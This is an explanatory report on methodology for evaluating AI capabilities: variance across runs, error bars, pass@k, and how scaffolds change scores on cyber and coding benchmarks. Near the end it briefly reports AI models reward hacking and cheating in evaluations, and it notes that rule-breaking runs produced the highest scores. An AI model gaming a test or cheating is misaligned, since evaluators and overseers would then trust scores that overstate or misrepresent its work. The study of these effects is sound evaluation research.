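| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered METR's estimate for o3 by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised it by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the tasks and from chance, and a relatively small share from the software. This fits o3 well but GPT-4o less well, since the software alone lowered GPT-4o's estimate by about a third on the old tasks. When METR compared scores task by task, both models did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR thinks the scaffold there helped them perform slightly better.

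Across the whole series, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. These changes may not be equally important. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot, so GPT-4 may have done only slightly worse on the new tasks.

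METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the confidence intervals of the old ones. This is weak reassurance, because the old intervals were very wide. The one for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The intervals also allow for the variation that a completely new set of tasks would bring, but METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, some in altered form.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon also fell, from 165 days to 131, for models released since 2023. For the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR had to use its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for that figure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about the time people need for each task affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human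 times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore fairly robust to errors in the human times, but more sensitive to which tasks METR includes.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the new suite as already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of the tasks. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To link a series across such a change, an evaluator must run at least a few of the same models on both sets of tasks before their developers withdraw them.

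## Choosing how many runs to make

An evaluator can rebuild the model, the sandbox and the tasks exactly and still get a different score, because the same model rarely does the same thing twice. How many runs an evaluator needs depends on how much the outcomes vary, and on whether the evaluator is making a claim about only the tasks in the test or about all tasks like them.

### Why identical settings give different results

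A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero the software takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

In practice it doesn't, because computers round numbers. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, the result rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the two small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds down to 1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* to explain why a model's output depends on the hardware. The order in which the chips add numbers changes with the type of chip, the number of chips and the number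 of requests they process together (the batch size).

Such tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. They also tested a small reasoning model at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a short mathematics competition, and about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated the variation on AIME'24, but that format needs more memory and computing power. Changing the hardware could also lengthen or shorten answers by as much as 9,000 tokens, which matters when a run has a token budget.

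People who rent access to a model can't control any of this. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that outputs vary mainly because server load varies. Batch sizes rise and fall with traffic, so a request can get a different answer at a busy time than at a quiet one. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size didn't affect them, and then got consistent output from an open-weight model. Evaluators can do the same with open-weight models on their own hardware, but not with a model that only its developer can run.

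In a long run, a small early difference can change everything that follows, because the model bases each step on what it has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B tried to fix the same bug, both at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and fixed the bug.

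Runs usually diverge even earlier than this. For one agent, the median point of divergence was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero.

### How far the scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary across repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks ask an agent to fix problems in real software projects. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures into twelve configurations and ran each one ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of a configuration's ten rounds, each a single run at every task, differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in one scaffold with no change in settings. Most published scores come from only one round, so a new model that beats its predecessor by two or three points may have done so by chance.

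The standard deviation between rounds was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce it. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B's standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour that the evaluator is trying to measure. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a lower temperature could also hide the performance an attacker would get at a better setting.

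Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents, not dangerous capabilities, and their models were far weaker than the best models of 2026. Their scaffolds also kept the full record of each run, whereas AISI's scaffold replaces older parts with summaries, and this could add variation. Many dangerous capability evaluations also have fewer tasks, which is a reason to expect more noise. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points with 500 tasks, it would be about 5.3 points with 40 tasks of the same mix (1.5 × √(500/40)).

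With only one task, chance can easily hide the difference between two systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. A typical pairing's results varied more from run to run than the averages varied across the six pairings. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, drawing three runs from each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

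### Working out the error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true score that it estimates. For n tasks with K runs each, Miller's formula can be written as

SE = √((B + W/K) / n)

W is the variance within tasks, which is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the probability that the model solves a given task. B is the variance of p between tasks. More runs reduce only the part of the score's variance that comes from W.

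This formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a wider population, such as all hacking tasks of a certain type. If the claim is only about the tasks in the test, B drops out and the standard error is √(W/(nK)).

In the earlier invented example, a model solved 12 of 40 cyber tasks with one run each. Suppose that its true success rate is 80% on ten of the tasks, 40% on another ten and zero on the other 20. Its expected score is 30%, and the variances are

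W = (10 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.24 + 20 × 0) / 40 = 0.10

B = (10 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.4² + 20 × 0²) / 40 − 0.3² = 0.11

| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error for these 40 tasks (points) | Standard error for the wider population (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 400 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 5.2 |

The smaller errors apply to a direct replication, which uses the same tasks. If the developer and an outsider each run every task once, their scores will typically differ by about 7 points (5.0 × √2), or almost three tasks, even if the outsider copies everything perfectly. With five runs per task, the typical difference falls to about 3 points.

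For a conceptual replication with new tasks, the larger errors apply, and extra runs soon help very little. Going from five runs per task to ten doubles the cost but lowers the standard error only from 5.7 to 5.5 points. Spreading 200 runs over 200 different tasks would lower it to 3.2 points, but someone would have to write 160 more tasks, which takes expert time for cyberattacks or biology.

Even so, it helps to run each task more than once because, as the earlier example with retries showed, a single run can't distinguish tasks that a model always fails from those it sometimes solves. For this reason, Princeton University researchers recommend making repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an option in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on evaluations. They use five runs per task.

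A common mistake is to treat 200 runs on 40 tasks as if they were 200 separate tasks. In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.2 points, which overstates the uncertainty for those 40 tasks and greatly understates it for the wider population of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows the effect in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task. Treating every run as a separate task gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct estimate for the wider population was 7.3.

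To test whether one model is better than another, Miller recommends running both on the same tasks and analysing the difference on each task. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variance between tasks cancels out. With a small test set, an evaluator can still detect only large differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, an evaluator who makes one run per question has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points. With ten runs per question, the detectable difference falls to 7.5 points. For 40 tasks, Miller's formula gives about 30 points with one run per task and 17 with ten.

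### When tasks resemble one another

These calculations assume the tasks are independent, but many test sets contain groups of similar tasks. Several hacking tasks may use the same simulated network or involve the same kind of flaw. A model that can solve one can probably solve the others, so the group provides less information than the same number of unrelated tasks.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this with real results. Scores on 40 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, which rose to 9.0 when all 40 came from two software projects. The effect was much stronger for school mathematics problems made by changing the details of templates. Scores on 100 problems, each from a different template, had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 for ten versions each of ten templates.

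A rule from survey research gives a rough correction. If each group contains m tasks and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 40 cyber tasks came from eight networks with five tasks each, and the correlation within each network was 0.25. With one run per task, the standard error for the wider population would rise by a factor of √2, from 7.2 to 10.2 points.

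Evaluators can also estimate a "clustered" standard error directly from the results. When Miller did this for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs many groups. Qiu tried a related method, which repeatedly resamples whole groups, on 40 tasks from two software projects. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With a single project, they never contained it, because one group provides no information about how groups differ.

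Qiu takes that information from earlier models. For test sets drawn from two or more projects, the results of ten earlier systems predicted the increase in the standard deviation for a typical new system to within 3%. Developers and institutes that reuse a private test set could do the same if they have kept the results for each task. An outsider could do it only if the developer or institute published those results.

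AISI's The Last Ones is an extreme case because it is a single network. Ten runs give some idea of how often a model can take over that network, but even a thousand runs would not show how the model's success rate varies across networks.

### Error bars for small test sets

Most published error bars are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This calculation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred results. They simulated test sets with known true scores and checked how often the intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller test sets they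 contained it even less often.

The method breaks down completely when a model fails every run. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator had proved that success was impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian calculation. The 95% intervals for ten runs look like this:

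| Successes in ten runs | Usual approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |

The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones three times, so its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in nine to three in five.

Miller recommends the usual approximation, but also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works for tests of that size, so they and Miller disagree mostly about small tests. Small tests matter here because long cyber tasks are expensive to build and run. Grouped tasks make the problem worse. In the simulations, clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow with little data, and only a Bayesian model that took the groups into account worked at every size.

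The number of runs is especially important when an evaluator sees no successes and wants to claim that a model lacks a capability. If a model's true success rate on a task is 5%, ten runs will all fail 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 runs with no successes. Even a 5% success rate matters, because an attacker who can make 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

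### Which success rate matters

The score with one run per task is also called pass@1. For the invented model with 40 tasks, it is 30%. The other measures come from working out the chance for each task and then averaging:

pass@5 = (10 × (1 − 0.2⁵) + 10 × (1 − 0.6⁵) + 20 × 0) / 40 ≈ 48%

pass^5 = (10 × 0.8⁵ + 10 × 0.4⁵ + 20 × 0) / 40 ≈ 8%

The order of these steps matters. Applying the formulas directly to the 30% average would give 83% for pass@5 and 0.2% for pass^5. Both figures are badly wrong because this calculation treats every task as equally hard for the model.

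Real agents show similar gaps. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% in one scaffold. Devstral-2, a stronger model, was more consistent in the other scaffold, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

Estimating these measures from a limited number of runs takes some care. The standard method looks at every possible group of k runs among the N that the evaluator made. If c of the N runs succeeded, the estimates for a task are

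pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the early Mythos Preview checkpoint, this gives a pass@3 of 1 − 35/120, or 71%, and a pass^3 of 1/120, or just under 1%. The earlier figures of 66% and 3% took a shortcut by treating 30% as the exact success rate. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because it effectively counts the same run more than once. The standard method needs at least k runs per task, so nobody can use it to estimate pass@5 from three runs.

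The right measure depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. Pass@k suits an attacker searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer, where failed attempts use only tokens and nobody notices them. In that case, k should reflect the attacker's budget. Pass@1 is a better guide for an intrusion into a monitored network, where the first failure may alert the defenders. Pass@1 also gives the expected cost of a success. Pass^k applies when one failure ruins the plan, for example if a model has to get past the same security check every day for a week.

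Pass@k also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy when the goal is to take over a computer, but much harder when the model has written five different laboratory protocols and the user lacks the expertise to choose between them. In that case, pass@5 overstates the help the user gets. Pass@k can also understate the danger from a skilled attacker who learns from each failure, because it treats the attempts as independent.

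A grader that sometimes accepts failures distorts pass@k more than pass@1. If it wrongly accepts 2% of failed runs, a task that the model can never solve will have a pass@5 of almost 10%. Invalid runs can also be the ones that score best. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, only ten of 312 runs broke the rules about using data, but they included the seven highest scores. Anyone who reports the best of several runs should therefore check that run first.

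The choice of measure could change the developer's decision. If its 50% threshold is supposed to cover attackers who can try five times, the relevant figure is the pass@5 of 48%, just below the threshold, rather than the pass@1 of 30%. But the 48% figure assumes that the model can never solve the 20 unsolved tasks. If it could solve each of them 5% of the time, its pass@1 would rise only to 32.5%, but its pass@5 would rise to 59%, above the threshold.

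One run per task could easily miss this, since the chance of seeing no successes in 20 runs on those tasks would be 36% (0.95²⁰). With five runs per task, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be only 0.6%. The extra 160 runs would narrow the error bars and could also show this developer that the model is over the threshold.

### What the extra runs cost

Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds needed to detect a difference between two systems on the same tasks. With an 80% chance of detecting a true difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it comes to roughly

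rounds per system ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points in their study, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine rounds and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of rounds needed. In the example with 40 tasks, the standard deviation of a round is 5 points, so detecting a 10-point difference takes four rounds, a 5-point difference takes 16, and a 2-point difference takes 100.

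Many published comparisons probably used too few runs to confirm the differences they report. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collects the margins by which nine papers reported that one method for automatically improving agents beat another. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench, confirming the median margin of 3.4 points would take 23 independent runs of each method, and confirming a margin of 1.2 points would take 181.

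AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and they succeeded in 30% and 60% of runs. If those were their true success rates, AISI would have needed about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, that could use up to 8 billion tokens on a single task.

The 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens in total, or about 426,000 each, and the models they hosted themselves took around 3,500 GPU hours. The same number of tokens would be enough for only 256 full-length runs of The Last Ones. Prices per token also vary. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that, at list prices, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another. Most of the difference came from how much repeated input the hosting service had stored and could reuse at a discount.

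An evaluator with a limited budget doesn't need the same precision for every claim. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, but distinguishing between two agents that used the same model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

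## Choosing the prompts and the scaffold

Repeating an evaluation reduces the effect of chance, but every run normally uses the same prompts and scaffold. If these keep the model from performing as well as it can, more runs will make the score more precise, but it will still be too low. In some experiments, changing the scaffold moved a score by more than 20 percentage points, while in others it made almost no difference.

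### How scaffolds work

Even a simple loop of action and observation, like the ReAct scaffold AISI used for The Last Ones, involves choices that can affect the score, such as which tools the model has, how much of a long output it sees and what happens when a command fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated networks when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves what matters from earlier in a long run, as AISI's summaries do. Without compaction, a model may lose track of what it has already tried.

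Other scaffolds divide the work between several roles, often all played by the same model with different instructions. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested one called Planner-Actor-Rater. The planner writes a short list of steps but may not use tools or answer the question. The actor follows the plan, uses the tools and submits an answer. The rater then accepts the answer or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the planner revises the plan. METR's Triframe scaffold follows a similar process before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. Extra roles can catch mistakes, but a bad plan or a wrong rating can also lead the model away from a good answer.

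Commercial coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are scaffolds too. According to METR, Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files, while Claude Code also lets the main agent start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep to-do lists. OpenAI and Anthropic have also optimised these agents for their own models.

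People mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, so models can behave oddly when an automated test runs them in these products. In METR's runs, GPT-5 often finished its work in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noted at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

### Evidence of large effects

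Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants whose questions require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The scaffolds were ReAct, Planner-Actor-Rater and a simpler "planner-then-executor", in which the model writes one plan, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Five models made three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Starace registered the study in advance but departed from the plan in several ways, such as leaving the models' reasoning modes off.

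The table gives the Level 2 scores, leaving out runs that a software fault interrupted. The last two columns show the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, calculated before rounding.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap without faulted runs | Gap if faulted runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
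| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The fault arose when Anthropic's service reported certain failed web requests. It ended 43 of Opus's 258 Planner-Actor-Rater runs at Level 2 but none of its ReAct runs. The gap between these two scaffolds is 14 points if all 43 runs would have failed anyway, and 31 points if all would have succeeded. The 28-point figure assumes they would have succeeded about as often as the other runs, a rate that may be too high if the fault was more common on hard questions.

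The ReAct scaffold also gave the model different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with that of the scaffold's structure. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and they differed by only about 1 point for Opus and about 4 points for Sonnet and GPT-5.5. However, Planner-Actor-Rater was 26 points better for Haiku and 11 points worse for Gemini. Opus's large gap with ReAct may therefore be due more to the tools, or to having a plan at all, than to the rater.

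Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At Level 1, this was true of the Anthropic models. Excluding the faulted runs, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap of all.

GAIA doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but two projects in 2024 found large effects in cyber evaluations. The first was Naptime, the scaffold behind GPT-4 Turbo's improved score in the earlier example. Glazunov and Brand (2024) developed it at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 had given models a program's source code and asked for an answer with no written reasoning. Based on the low scores, Meta's researchers concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Naptime let models reason, look through the code, test the program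 and check their results in up to 16 steps.

The headline improvement on the buffer overflow tests, from 5% to 100%, compares one attempt in the original setup to the best of up to 20 attempts in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand also reran the original setup themselves, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Model | Original setup, 1 attempt | Original setup, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
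|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

The new scaffold helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than the extra attempts did. It hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, because smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt to state the goal explicitly, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%.

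On a second set of tests, about memory corruption, most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with one attempt came from a change to the test programs, not from the scaffold. Its score rose from 16% to 32% when Glazunov and Brand made the programs' memory errors easier to detect, and Naptime added only 4 more points. Some of the tests also had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score in Naptime with 20 attempts fell from 76% to 55%.

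The second project concerned InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking exercises at high-school level. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 exercises it tried. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, solved 81 of 85 with OpenAI models. Their scaffold was a ReAct loop with a planning step, and they allowed up to five attempts per exercise. The models, exercises and number of attempts all differed from Google DeepMind's, so these two scores can't show how much the scaffold contributed.

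Palisade's own experiments are more informative. In a basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises with one attempt and 43 with ten. The final agent, which used GPT-4o for its actions and a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning, solved 81. It still solved 79 when GPT-4o also did the planning, so the stronger planner explains little of the improvement. Other single changes to the scaffold also had little effect. The agent solved 78 exercises without the planning step, 78 without the extra software, and 77 with ten turns instead of 30.

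Some of the success may have come from memorization. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit answers without working on the exercises, it got nine right, and they suspected some exercises had been in the models' training data.

Large gaps also appear in more recent coding tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

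### Evidence of small effects

In February 2026, METR tested sceptics' suggestion that the simple scaffolds behind its time horizon estimates must be much worse than commercial products. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its existing estimates for the same models in ReAct and Triframe, respectively. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

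METR also looked for reasons the commercial agents might have done badly. It read transcripts of tasks on which they did much worse than its own scaffolds and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. It corrected those scores. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. METR still thought better prompts, such as an instruction not to give up early, could moderately improve the agents' performance. It also thought GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might do better in Codex, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon.

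*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, similarly found that complicated scaffolds aren't reliably better. It lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in three scaffolds, and a minimal scaffold scored within a point of the best one.

The most direct evidence from cyber evaluations comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led one, on whether agents handle fraud and sensitive information safely in nine languages. The UK's AISI led the other, on cyber capabilities, which it ran with the EU AI Office and Australia. The aim was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models, so the report identifies the two open-weight models only as "Model E" and "Model F".

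The institutes used 79 InterCode exercises and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level ones. In the standard setup, the models made ten attempts at each exercise with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, a temperature of 0.7 and tools for entering system commands and running Python. The institutes then changed the setup in several ways:

- **Prompts:** They tried a prompt with extra instructions to reason and one with a worked example. On InterCode, Model E's average fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and Model F's from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. Across all the tests, the effect of the prompt was not significant.
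- **Tools:** Removing either the command tool or the Python tool had no significant effect on the success rate. The models usually found a way around the problem, for example by starting Python with a system command. However, on InterCode, removing the Python tool increased token use by a factor of 13 for Model E and 120 for Model F.
- **Temperature:** One model did worse at higher temperatures and the other was largely unaffected. The detailed results identify the sensitive one as Model E, but the summary of findings names Model F. Two separate analyses in the report support the detailed results, so the summary is probably wrong.
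- **Token limit:** Doubling the limit made almost no difference.
- **Attempts:** The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. About half of the InterCode exercises (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F) had both successes and failures.

Faults in the test environment may have mattered more than some of these choices. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or failed connections in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one exercise, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong name for a file. Seah and colleagues caution that they tested only two models and a few variations, and that the margins of error were wide.

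*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found an apparent scaffold effect that had a different cause. It tested six models with direct questions and with three scaffolds, on four benchmarks for traits such as bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily). One scaffold, "map-reduce", splits a problem into parts, sends each to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. It lowered scores by 7.3 points.

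Gringras then found that the questions were multiple-choice, but the scaffold had left the answer options out of at least 96% of the messages it sent to the copies. A version of the scaffold that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. When Gringras compared only questions of the same format, multiple-choice or open-ended, the scaffold's effect disappeared.

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes had a similar problem in an earlier exercise. Gringras recounts that they gave the same model the same mathematics test and got different results, which they eventually traced to token limits and to how their software extracted answers from the model's text. When two teams get different scores, it therefore makes sense to read the model's exact input and output before comparing scaffold designs.

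### What could explain the disagreement

Part of the explanation is that the original setup was so bad. CyberSecEval 2 did not let models reason in writing or try anything out, and Palisade's basic scaffold cut off every output after 500 characters and stopped after ten actions. Removing such obstacles can help a lot. METR, by contrast, compared scaffolds that already let the model work through a task with suitable tools, so there was less for a commercial agent to improve.

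Changing one thing at a time can also hide how much the scaffold matters as a whole. The models in the joint exercise could use the remaining tool in place of a missing one, and Palisade's final agent could lose any single improvement and still solve most exercises. But Palisade's improvements together nearly doubled the number solved. Results like the joint exercise's show that a reasonable scaffold can tolerate small changes, though a poor scaffold might still do worse.

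The difficulty of the tasks matters too. A scaffold can't improve a score much if the model already solves nearly everything, or if it can't solve the tasks whatever help it gets. In the joint exercise, both models solved only around 10% of Cybench, which left little room for a worse prompt to lower the score. Scaffolds probably matter most for tasks just within or just beyond a model's reach, which are often the kind that capability thresholds are about. Opus's results on GAIA would fit this, since the gap was small on the easier questions and large on the harder ones.

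The best scaffold can also depend on the model. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. No scaffold was best for every model. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points, but for Qwen3.8-27B they differed by 39.2. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold and found that the best scaffold for each model can vary by task. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. Researchers who test only one or two models could easily miss an effect like Qwen's, or find it and wrongly assume that it is typical.

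Averages across models can hide opposite effects. In Gringras's study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.4% of the variation in results, and all three scaffolds slightly improved the average score for sycophancy. But map-reduce lowered Claude Opus's score on that test from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence that a scaffold will barely change the score of the particular model being tested.

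Chance can make effects look smaller or larger than they are. METR's time horizons have wide margins of error, so its test could have missed a substantial difference. In the joint exercise, the 5-point drops on InterCode may be real even though the overall effect of prompts was not significant. On the other hand, even if several scaffolds are equally good, their scores will differ in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points for a single round of 500 coding tasks. With that much random variation, the best and worst of seven identical scaffolds would differ by about 4 points on average. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of their smaller gaps may be mostly noise.

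### One fixed scaffold, the strongest one or several

A fixed scaffold is the natural choice for a direct replication or a controlled comparison. It takes few resources, and an outsider can run it if the evaluator publishes it. But it can still favour one model over another. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

A fixed scaffold can also hide differences between models by making too many decisions for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared scaffolds that left more or fewer decisions to the model. The models tied when the scaffold made all the important decisions, such as what to do after an error, but differed in reliability when they made those decisions themselves. If two models get the same score, an evaluator should check how much the scaffold left each of them to do.

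To show that a model lacks a capability, evaluators need to use the strongest available scaffold, but it is hard to know which one that is. OpenAI considers it impractical to build a custom scaffold for every combination of task and model. Instead, it gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the most out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a guide to setting up Codex. Someone who repeats a test later may not have such guidance, so evaluators should say whether they had it.

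A stronger scaffold may also raise the score by leading the model to cheat more often. METR suspects that the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The one direct test, *BAITBENCH* (2026), found no clear effect when it moved two models from their developers' own scaffolds to a shared one. The rate of reward hacking rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither change was significant. Evaluators should still check for cheating before they attribute a higher score to better elicitation.

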